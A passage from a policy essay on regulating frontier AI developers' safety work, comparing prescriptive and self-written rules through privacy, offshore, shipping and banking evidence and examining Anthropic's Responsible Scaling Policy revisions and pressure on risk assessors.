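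The prescriptive version helps a weak safety team much more than a strong one. If management would rather skip the test, the head of safety can point to the legal requirement instead of negotiating. But once most models score above 90 percent, the test provides little information, and a strong team still has to run it while finding time to develop a better one. The listed filters create a similar problem. If they are legally sufficient, a researcher who wants to spend a month attacking them has to justify the expense.

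Outcome-based rules require someone to measure the outcome, which is hard to do reliably. Suppose a rule lets a model raise novices' success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent with it. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is therefore about 14 points, which is wider than the limit. To narrow it to 5 points, the developer would need about 385 people in each group for every model it wanted to release. The company would also want a low figure, and whoever runs the trial has many ways to get one, such as recruiting novices who give up easily.

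The legislature could avoid trials by penalising developers only for actual attacks. But attacks should be so rare that their absence is weak evidence of safety. If ten developers went three years without one, the record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent at each. A safety team would get no useful feedback from such a rule until an attack had happened.

A management-based standard, which lets the company write its own plan, gives the safety team the most interesting work and probably the most influence, because few other people in the company can write the threat model. It also depends most on the team being good and on management accepting an inconvenient plan. A developer could fully comply even if it set its threshold just above the capabilities it expects its next model to have.

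### Privacy officers in five countries

Corporate privacy is a useful test of whether a vaguer law strengthens internal specialists. Countries with similar aims have regulated it differently, and large companies employ privacy officers whose work resembles a safety team's.

Critics considered privacy law in the United States weak and incomplete, and a 1994 study of seven American companies found that executives rarely thought about privacy when they made important decisions. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, found that pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, campaigners, the press and the market had since made privacy officers important at leading companies, even though the statutes were still patchy.

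They then extended the research to Europe. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) compares the United States, Germany, France and Spain. Bamberger also lists the United Kingdom in IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016), a video from a conference of the privacy officers' professional association. By the time of the 2013 paper, the research had involved more than sixty interviews, most in person and up to two and a quarter hours long. The main interviewees ran privacy at companies, usually large ones, and had been recommended as leaders by academics, lawyers, campaigners, regulators and journalists. The researchers also spoke to regulators and outside lawyers, and read internal documents.

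In Germany and the United States, the head of privacy was senior and had access to top management. Staff with privacy training worked inside the business units, so they could raise problems while products were still being designed. Spanish companies mostly left privacy to a central legal department. French companies varied, but in both France and Spain the work centred on meeting formal reporting requirements.

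Bamberger and Mulligan explain this partly by who interpreted the law. The French regulator gave companies increasingly detailed guidance on how to register their databases, and the Spanish regulator publicly punished companies that broke formal requirements. Companies in both countries needed someone to get the forms right, but had little reason to pay for anyone to think about privacy more broadly. German agencies mainly gave advice and could not issue binding regulations, while in the US the FTC enforced a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. German and American companies therefore had to work out for themselves what the law required, and they hired people who could do it. Those people gained influence because executives needed them to predict what regulators and the public would accept.

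German officers told the researchers they could comply with the law and did. French and Spanish officers often said full compliance was impossible however hard they tried. A French officer who had worked in all four countries thought they meant different things by "compliance". The Germans meant a programme that a company ran, while the French and Spanish judged compliance by whether every formality was complete.

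The evidence is less clear-cut than the contrast between "more ambiguous" and "more rule-bound" countries on Penguin's page for *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), the book that came out of this research. German privacy law is comprehensive and more detailed than the FTC's mandate, but companies still have to interpret it. German companies also have works councils, which represent employees and often press management on privacy, and privacy officers whose independence the law protects. American companies face campaigners and lawsuits. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that regulation can make firms act against their financial interests without a strong civil society or a realistic risk of litigation.

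So a vague law seems to strengthen a company's internal experts when outsiders can impose serious consequences for a bad interpretation. AI developers do face campaigners, journalists and worried employees, but an AI law with a low maximum fine and no one to challenge a poor safety framework would be vague without creating those consequences.

### What product designers remembered

Privacy officers can describe the programme they have built, but they do not write the code. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) therefore spent 16 months in 2016 and 2017 interviewing nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers who worked or had worked at companies ranging from Google and Facebook to start-ups. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms.

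Most of the designers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. Some equated it with encryption, and others thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data. Eleven recalled that their company had discussed privacy only when they joined, in one case in a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from the privacy team. When a privacy question came up, the engineers usually relied on their own intuition.

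Former Google employees described a privacy team that was supposed to take part in design but mostly reviewed products at the end, to see whether anyone could hack them. One employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In-house lawyers at several companies said they were available and waited for designers to come to them, but designers with no privacy training often did not realise they had anything to ask.

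Waldman blames weak American law as well as separate departments and teams made up only of engineers. He reports that companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention did better at building privacy into their designs. If he is right, American companies had too little pressure from regulators rather than too many rules.

The two pieces of research do not contradict each other, because they sampled different people. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose officers whom others in the field admired, and did not mean the results to apply to companies in general. Their interviews are good evidence of what leading officers thought and had set up, and of how these accounts differed between countries. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary companies or finished products, because a person who has spent years building a programme is not the best judge of whether it works. (The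 IAPP gave the two researchers an award in 2016, and its members had good reason to like the findings.)

Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through earlier ones and met others at conferences, and he does not claim that they represent designers as a whole. His interviews show that a company can have a privacy team that some of its engineers never encounter, but not how common this is. He studied only the United States, so the interviews also can't show whether French and Spanish designers heard even less about privacy.

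Researchers could learn more by interviewing both the officers and the designers at the same companies, and this would be worth doing at AI developers too. A head of safety can explain what the framework requires, but the engineers who train the models know whether anyone has ever changed a training run because of it.

### Safety cases offshore and in chemical plants

The offshore oil industry has gone further than most in making companies justify their own safety measures. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A system of written permits was supposed to prevent this, but workers did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited the month before and missed the weakness.

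Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. In his 1990 report, he criticised a regime that relied too much on detailed regulations and superficial inspections, and recommended that each operator produce a safety case for its installation. Regulations that followed in 1992 required the operator to identify the major hazards, show that it had controlled the risks, and get the regulator to accept the case.

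A safety case requires more from internal staff than a list of completed tests does. An AI safety team writing one would have to explain why its biology tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had it. That explanation is often the weakest part of an assessment, and a prescriptive rule lets the team leave it out. It is hard to tell how much safety cases have achieved offshore. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of the 1988 one since, but such disasters were rare before then too, and equipment and attitudes changed over the same period that safety cases were in use.

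Writing a safety case teaches a company's staff only if they write it themselves. In *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), edited by Le Coze and Journé, Jean-Christophe Le Coze reports that most companies with hazardous industrial sites in France pay consultants to produce the safety case, including some companies with the expertise to do the work themselves. Government inspectors then examine it and can require a review by another expert, whom the company selects and pays. A site can therefore have a thorough safety case that its own engineers barely know.

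Even a plan the company writes itself can fail if head office writes it for individual sites. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair, who study regulation in Australia, looked at mining companies whose head offices had written safety systems for all their mines. The systems worked at some mines but not at others. Where workers and managers distrusted each other or head office, people followed the system formally without changing how they worked.

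Distrust especially harms a management-based rule because the company's plan depends on honest information. A miner who expects blame will not report a near miss, and the company then revises its plan using records that make the mine look safer than it is. An AI developer may have only a few offices, but its safety, research and product groups can distrust one another just as much. If researchers think the safety team will use any odd result to delay their project, they have a reason not to mention it.

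### When the plan turns into paperwork

Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules in 2013 and found two views of what the rules are for. In the first, experts write the rules and workers follow them, so any departure is an error. In the second, rules grow out of experience, and skilled workers have to adapt them to situations nobody predicted. Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two, with organisations continually checking and revising their rules based on what happens at work.

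A company-written safety plan could work this way, since the people who use it are close enough to change it. In shipping, such plans often seem to have gone wrong. Kristine Størkersen, a Norwegian safety researcher, describes what she calls "auditism" in a chapter in Le Coze and Journé, where the idea of an audit shapes how people organise, perform and talk about their work.

She traces it to rules that set goals and leave the methods to companies. The company then has to prove that it has met the goals, and an auditor can check a record more easily than a captain's judgement. Managers therefore break the work into standard, countable tasks. Over time the crew has to both run the ship and produce evidence about how it is run. After an accident or a bad audit, the company adds more tasks, which produce more records to audit. One captain, asked what he put in his reports, replied, "We answer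 what we know our parents want to hear."

This is a problem for supporters of management-based rules, because the paperwork starts with the company's freedom to write its own plan. A prescriptive rule at least limits what the company has to prove. Størkersen's evidence is limited, though, and comes mainly from interviews in shipping and fish farming. She presents the chapter as a reflection and does not measure how many hours the extra tasks take or whether they cause accidents. She also accepts that audits and safety management systems have many benefits, which she leaves aside.

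Drew Rae and David Provan, two safety researchers in Australia, distinguish "safety work", the things people do in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", which is whether the job is actually safe. Writing a biology threat model is safety work whether the team uses it to find and fix a hole in the AI model's safeguards or just files it away, but only the first makes the AI model safer.

Outside auditors can make this worse if they look only at the paperwork. In Le Coze and Journé, Jean-Pierre Galland describes PIP, a French manufacturer whose breast implants burst or leaked. The German certification company Tüv had audited PIP's management system but usually did not examine any implants. Tüv argued that the European rules allowed this, and Galland agrees. He adds that manufacturers and certifiers increasingly choose checks of management systems over checks of products because they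 are faster and cheaper.

Several signs suggest that an AI developer's safety plan is turning into paperwork:

- Staff write records that no rule or procedure requires, in case someone asks for them later.
- The company adds tasks after every incident or audit and hardly ever removes one.
- People who do not run the tests write the plan, or consultants do.
- The team chooses tests that give a neat score over tests that would tell it more.
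- Staff tell assessors what they think the assessors want to hear.
- Engineers who train the models cannot say what the plan requires of them.
- No assessment has ever delayed a release or led anyone to change a safeguard.

None of these signs is conclusive. A company whose models are safe might never need to delay one, and a careful team may keep more records than required because it expects to learn from them. A regulator could still learn a lot by asking a developer for the last three decisions that its safety plan changed.

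### Starting with principles and adding rules later

If detailed rules go out of date and company-written plans turn into paperwork, a government might change the form of its rules as it learns more. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach for the most capable AI models. Policymakers would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor compliance, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, though some could be specific from the start.

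Schuett and colleagues argue that a regulator who wrote a detailed rule today would probably get it wrong, because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new. They think developers are in the best position to invent better practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public interest. In their view, regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, and they acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

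Most of this still seems right for biological testing. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge practices they could not have designed. They can at least compare several developers' plans and ask one why it left out a test that the others run. But a plan can look convincing to someone who has never run such a trial, and PIP's paperwork satisfied a professional certifier. A regulator would need staff who could do the safety team's job, and developers are trying to hire the same people.

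The American state laws follow only part of the proposal. California's law does not require anyone outside a company to judge whether its safety framework is good enough, and the Illinois audit checks only compliance. New York comes closest, because its new office can write further rules as it learns. Without close oversight, starting with principles mostly means trusting the developers, which Schuett and colleagues do not recommend.

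It is also unclear how a government would know when to turn a principle into a rule. Legislators are likely to copy what most developers already do, including tests that are about to become useless. Safety teams would then have to keep running tests they had once chosen to run, just as they wanted to stop. Bamberger and Mulligan cite research on how people come to treat a specific rule as the goal and forget what it was for.

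It would be sensible to write a method into detailed rules only when developers and outside testers agree that it works and expect it to keep working as models improve. Deadlines for reporting incidents already meet this condition, but biology tests don't, because a test that challenges one model may be trivial for the next.

Rules can become more specific without becoming prescriptive. HACCP specifies in detail how a meat firm must plan but lets the firm choose its own limits and equipment. An AI regulator could begin by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risk of biological misuse. Later it could require them to test a version of the model without its safeguards, explain why the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, and have someone who did not build the model review the results. These requirements would make it harder to do the work badly, but the team would still choose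 the tests.

If the regulator eventually requires a particular test, it could give the requirement an expiry date and let developers substitute a harder test. The safety team could then drop a test that had stopped working without waiting for the law to change, and the time it spent developing a replacement would count towards compliance.

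## Attaching consequences to a company's own promises and risk assessments

A developer risks little by writing a safety framework that nobody enforces. Once a regulator can fine the company for breaking the framework, the people who write it may promise less, so that the company has fewer promises to break. If a finding of high risk would have consequences, such as delaying a product, the assessors may also come under pressure to find less risk.

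Suppose a safety team plans to have experts attack each new model's safeguards for 500 hours before release, and expects to manage this nine times out of ten. In a voluntary framework, the team might publish the figure and explain the occasional miss. If a miss is illegal, the company's lawyers will probably suggest promising "appropriate expert testing" instead. The team may still do the 500 hours, but a manager in a hurry can reduce the hours without breaking any commitment.

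Outsiders can at least read a weak promise and complain about it. Pressure on assessors is harder to detect because it affects many small, mostly unpublished choices about how to run a test and interpret the results.

### What Anthropic's policy achieved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, shows both effects, though it only resembles an external standard. Anthropic imposed the policy on itself and could revise it, no regulator enforced it, and competitors did not have to follow it.

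The policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains why. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic, led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, so he is describing the faults of a policy he wanted to replace. He also helped METR develop the original idea and credits the old policy with several things.

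The clearest gain was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks aimed at certain dangerous uses without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, a type of filter, largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks.

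Once the filters existed, engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. The policy made it clear to all of them that leadership wanted this done, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Without such a public goal, a safety team would have had to persuade each department separately.

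Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. A critic who commented on his post guessed that someone could still jailbreak any current model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. (The critic admitted to having thought about the question for perhaps five hours.)

Writing a report also helped Anthropic's safety work, as a company would hope a reporting duty would. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards, staff wrote a report for the board and the public on why the safeguards met the standard. Gathering the information showed them where the defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

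The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security staff and concentrate on protecting model weights, in particular by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good but worries that the company may have neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. Employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled insiders with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the new data limits.

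He also warns that policies like this can divert safety staff from more important work, since the people who care most about safety often do much of the compliance. If they find a requirement unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Both would crowd out discretionary work, but he describes them as risks and gives no figures for how much work the policy displaced.

### Pressure to stay below the threshold

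The policy's next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, caused more trouble. Staff generally understood them to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

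Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. As an employee he has an obvious reason to say so, and people under pressure are poor judges of whether it has affected them. But he also wanted to show that the old policy was harmful, and an example of an unreasonable judgment would have supported his argument.

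Anthropic's assessors did reach at least one conclusion that was burdensome for the company, despite uncertain evidence. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the conclusion required safeguards that the company was able to build. Assessors can admit that a model may be dangerous much more easily when the next step is difficult than when it is practically impossible.

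Karnofsky concludes that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore separates the goals from the assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report meant to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is. He expects the reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. But a bad finding may then change nothing. He hopes embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will be enough to make staff meet the goals.

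A law could require competitors to pause as well, so a company that admitted that its model was dangerous would fall less far behind. But a company that could not meet the law's requirement could not rewrite it either, so its managers would have even more reason to want a favourable assessment.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 say that people outside the company had relied on the commitment to pause. The critic who doubted the jailbreak defences recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company. Some had told the critic to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The policy always allowed revisions, but in the critic's experience employees dismissed people who said that Anthropic would revise it when a threshold became inconvenient. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment.

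Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He denies that a unilateral pause was ever a main goal of such policies, and replied to critics that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He also says he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known how people would react to later changes. This is direct evidence that people promise less when they expect a promise to be hard to withdraw, and here the only penalty was damage to the company's reputation.

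The commitment had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception changed. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower set of safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Protecting model weights against states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

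Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after looking at it closely. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly, which they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards and must now report on models it uses only internally.

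They still think Anthropic could have promised more. For example, it could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the goals in its Roadmap, which would protect an internal safety team more directly than a statement about pausing. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They conclude that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

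A company can promise much less than it plans to do, as Anthropic has with outside review. It intends to start regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports as soon as possible, and a review of the current report was under way when version 3.0 came out. But it has committed to such reviews only for extremely capable models, and only when it has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky says that Anthropic has almost no experience with these reviews and didn't want a commitment it would regret if no suitable reviewer was available. That is a reasonable concern for one company, but a regulator who reads only the commitments will underestimate what the safety team is doing and will have no way to make it continue.

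### Keeping the legal document separate

Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so deciding what to promise is now a legal decision. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic said it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

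The split may keep legal concerns from shaping the internal policy. Safety staff could then set a goal they might miss, admit uncertainty, and change a test that has stopped working without asking whether doing so exposes the company to a fine. Someone who wants the team to think clearly about risk would probably choose this arrangement.

On the other reading, the split lets a company limit its enforceable framework to the legal minimum while getting public credit for a voluntary policy it can abandon. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. About two months later, it dropped its best-known commitment, openly and with a long explanation, and the law did not prevent this. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its enforceable framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

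The two documents partly support each reading. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons of mass destruction and certain cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not leave them out of the legal document. On these subjects, the enforceable text is now broader than the voluntary one. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach, so it does much less to stop the safeguards from becoming weaker.

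Two documents could also mean twice the paperwork, depending partly on how much their contents overlap. Williams and Freund note that the information in the Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what California expects in its regular summaries and with the reports expected under the European code. The safety team loses little time if the same analysis serves all three, but if lawyers insist on separate versions, the team will have to spend time checking that they match.

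Many other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A developer that uses a single document for both purposes faces a harder choice, because it could be held in violation of any ambitious sentence it writes. It can keep the sentence and accept that risk, or write something vaguer. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

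A state official can check for this by comparing successive versions of a framework and asking the company why a number or a deadline has disappeared. It is more useful to compare the legal framework with what the safety team does. If a company has run the same test on every model for three years but won't promise to run it on the next one, the official should ask whether the company doubts the test's value or wants to be free to skip it.

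### When banks estimate their own risks

Banking offers much better evidence on how consequences affect assessments, because banks make thousands of estimates that can later be compared with actual losses. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, which is money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under older rules, the requirement for an ordinary company loan was a fixed percentage. Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and riskier loans then needed more capital.

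This should have made the rules more accurate, since banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, but it also meant that a lower risk estimate saved the bank money. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the result in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new system. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over up to five years. For a while, a bank's estimates therefore affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others, though it had to produce estimates for both.

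Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, one that had moved the loan to the new system and one that was still waiting to do so. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower where it affected the capital requirement.

The estimates also proved too low. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 based on the actual default rate. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that using actual defaults would have raised the capital requirement for all the loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

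Other results suggest that incentives played a part, though bad luck or bad modelling could explain some of this. Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new system, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky. The underestimates were largest where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same borrower. The problem was also worse under an advanced version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

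Most of the bias came from new loans. The estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when banks moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered old figures, which supervisors might have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to put into numbers, though they say their paper is not about fraud. An AI assessor could do much the same by leaving a worrying but ambiguous conversation with a model out of her report, and each figure in the report would still be correct.

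The American evidence is similar. When several banks share a large loan, each one estimates the same borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared these estimates for 14,870 loans at fifteen banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as one percentage point. That is enough to change the typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33 percent, and the capital requirement is based on that value.

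Plosser and Santos found that the pattern held within the same bank as its capital changed, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because more optimistic banks hold less capital and give lower estimates of risk. The gap was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. And the estimates of banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that those banks set rates using information they left out of the estimates they gave regulators.

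*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines trading instead of lending. Large banks report a figure called value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank's losses should exceed an accurate figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. Over 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, the average was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it.

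When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The relationship was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable figures. A developer that has fallen behind its competitors might have a similar reason to underestimate risk when accurate estimates matter most.

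Regulators penalise banks whose losses exceed the banks' own figures too often. A bank with up to four such days in a year stays in a "green" zone, and at five it enters a "yellow" zone with more scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks that had just crossed the line had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank below the line has a lot to lose by crossing it, while one just above already faces many of the consequences. A single large penalty can therefore be an effective deterrent only until a company incurs it.

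These findings do not apply directly to AI developers. Banks saved a known amount of money on each loan, whereas a developer might assess only a few models a year. Safety researchers may also care more than loan officers do about whether their estimates are true. The German results are still hard to dismiss, because supervisors had approved the banks' models and required the banks to check them every year. Approving an AI developer's test in advance would not guarantee an honest result either.

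### An estimate close to the threshold

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold of 50 on a test of dangerous biological ability. A model that reaches it must wait six months for new safeguards. The test has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new model's true score is 54, so it ought to wait.

If the assessor runs the test once, there is a 21 percent chance that the model will score below 50 by luck. Suppose it scores 52 instead, and her manager reasonably asks whether the graders were too generous, so she runs the test again. If that result is also too high, someone raises another fair question and she runs it a third time. When a result is below 50, nobody questions it and the model goes ahead. The chance that at least one of three independent runs will fall below 50 is 1 − 0.788³, or 51 percent, so the repeated test is slightly less likely than a coin toss to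 stop the model, even though nobody has lied.

This would rarely be possible if the true score were 65, since the chance of one low result in three is about 0.4 percent. The pressure matters most for models near the threshold.

The next table compares several ways of running the test. Because a procedure that delays every model would be useless, the table also includes a model with a true score of 46, which should not have to wait.

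| Procedure | Chance of clearing the model that should wait (true score 54) | Chance of delaying the model that should not (true score 46) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the test once | 21% | 21% |
| Repeat up to three times and stop at the first score below 50 | 51% | 1% |
| Run it three times and use the average | 8% | 8% |
| Run it once and treat 45 or more as crossing | 4% | 58% |
| Treat 45 or more as crossing, but repeat up to three times and stop at the first lower score | 10% | 19% |

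The easiest improvement is to decide in advance to run the test three times and average the results. This requires no more testing than the manager's questions caused, and it reduces both kinds of error. A safety margin protects against random error but delays many harmless models, and staff who resent those delays will look for reasons to repeat the test. An assessor also has to choose prompts, graders and ways of improving the model's performance, so she should write down those choices before she sees a result. She can't foresee every problem, but she can report all the runs and explain why she discounted any of them.

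### Reducing the pressure

Averaging makes a convenient result harder to get, but it doesn't reduce the company's incentive to get one. Increasing the consequences gradually could. In the example, a score of 49 instead of 51 saves the company six months. If each point above 40 required another two weeks of work on safeguards, the same two points would save four weeks. The drawback is that some safeguards, such as the filters, are either running or not, so they can't be added in steps.

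A regulator could also compare a developer's predictions with what happens later, as bank supervisors do. After trading losses in 2025, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. AI developers can't wait for catastrophes to check their estimates, but they could make predictions about smaller things. A developer might predict, with 95 percent confidence each time, that outsiders will not find a way past a particular safeguard within three months. If it made 20 of these predictions a year, it should expect to be wrong about once. If the predictions were independent, it would be wrong four or more times by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so that many errors would be a good reason to distrust its other estimates. Safety teams would probably learn from this even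 if no regulator asked for it.

Heavier penalties for hiding risk are harder to design. Plosser and Santos cite earlier work showing that the expected punishment must exceed the cost of honest reporting. If a six-month delay costs a developer $100 million and the state has a one in ten chance of discovering a slanted assessment, the penalty must be more than $1 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low to deter a slanted assessment in that case. But a billion-dollar penalty for bad estimates would also frighten honest assessors, who are sometimes wrong. It would make more sense to punish a company for concealing a test result than for making a mistaken prediction.

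Regulators can make a developer's risk assessment matter less by requiring minimum safeguards whatever it finds. Bank regulators have set similar floors under capital requirements, but the economist Colliard warns that these can backfire, because banks constrained by a floor lend less, which raises interest rates and gives other banks a reason to use more optimistic models. He argues that penalties aimed at banks that reported low risk can work better. This side effect depends on how credit markets work and may not arise in AI. Requiring basic filters and weight security would at least keep one bad assessment from leaving a model unprotected.

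Having two teams assess the same model separately would expose differences like those Plosser and Santos found between banks. But they warn that assessors who expect such a comparison may report what they think the others will say. The teams should therefore submit their estimates before seeing each other's.

The company can also divide the decision between people. A high estimate could automatically lead to more testing and a notice to the board, neither of which is very burdensome. Executives would then decide whether to delay the model, and would have to explain in writing if they went ahead. Anthropic has adopted part of this in version 3.0. If it proceeds partly on the argument that its model adds little to the risk competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. An assessor in such a system can report a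 high risk without deciding by herself to delay the model for six months. She still needs some protection from the executives who make that decision.

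## Giving internal safety staff legal authority and independence

An assessor may hesitate to report a high risk estimate if she expects to lose a promotion over it, even if the company has designed its tests carefully. A standard might protect her by changing her position in the company, and the table lists four ways to do this.

| What the standard does | What speaks for it | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
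| Requires the company to create the role | Regulators can check it cheaply, and colleagues know whom to ask | The company appoints someone junior, or someone whose main job is shipping products |
| Fixes whom the holder reports to | Executives can't soften bad news before the board hears it | Board members work part-time, and the holder still needs the executives' cooperation every day |
| Protects the holder from dismissal | She can give unwelcome advice without losing her job | Managers can freeze her pay, cut her budget or stop inviting her to meetings, and a bad officer gets the same protection |
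| Lets the holder stop work | The company has to answer her objection before it continues | She may never dare to use the power, or may use it wrongly at great cost |

Some Boeing employees have had the legal authority of the US aviation regulator, which is more authority than any AI standard gives safety staff.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design. It has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft better than its own staff do. In 2005, it set up a programme that lets a company run a unit of these delegates, and Boeing joined in 2009. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a delegate who performs an FAA task is legally distinct from the company and must act independently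 of it. The company has to give delegates enough authority and prevent their other duties from interfering with their FAA work.

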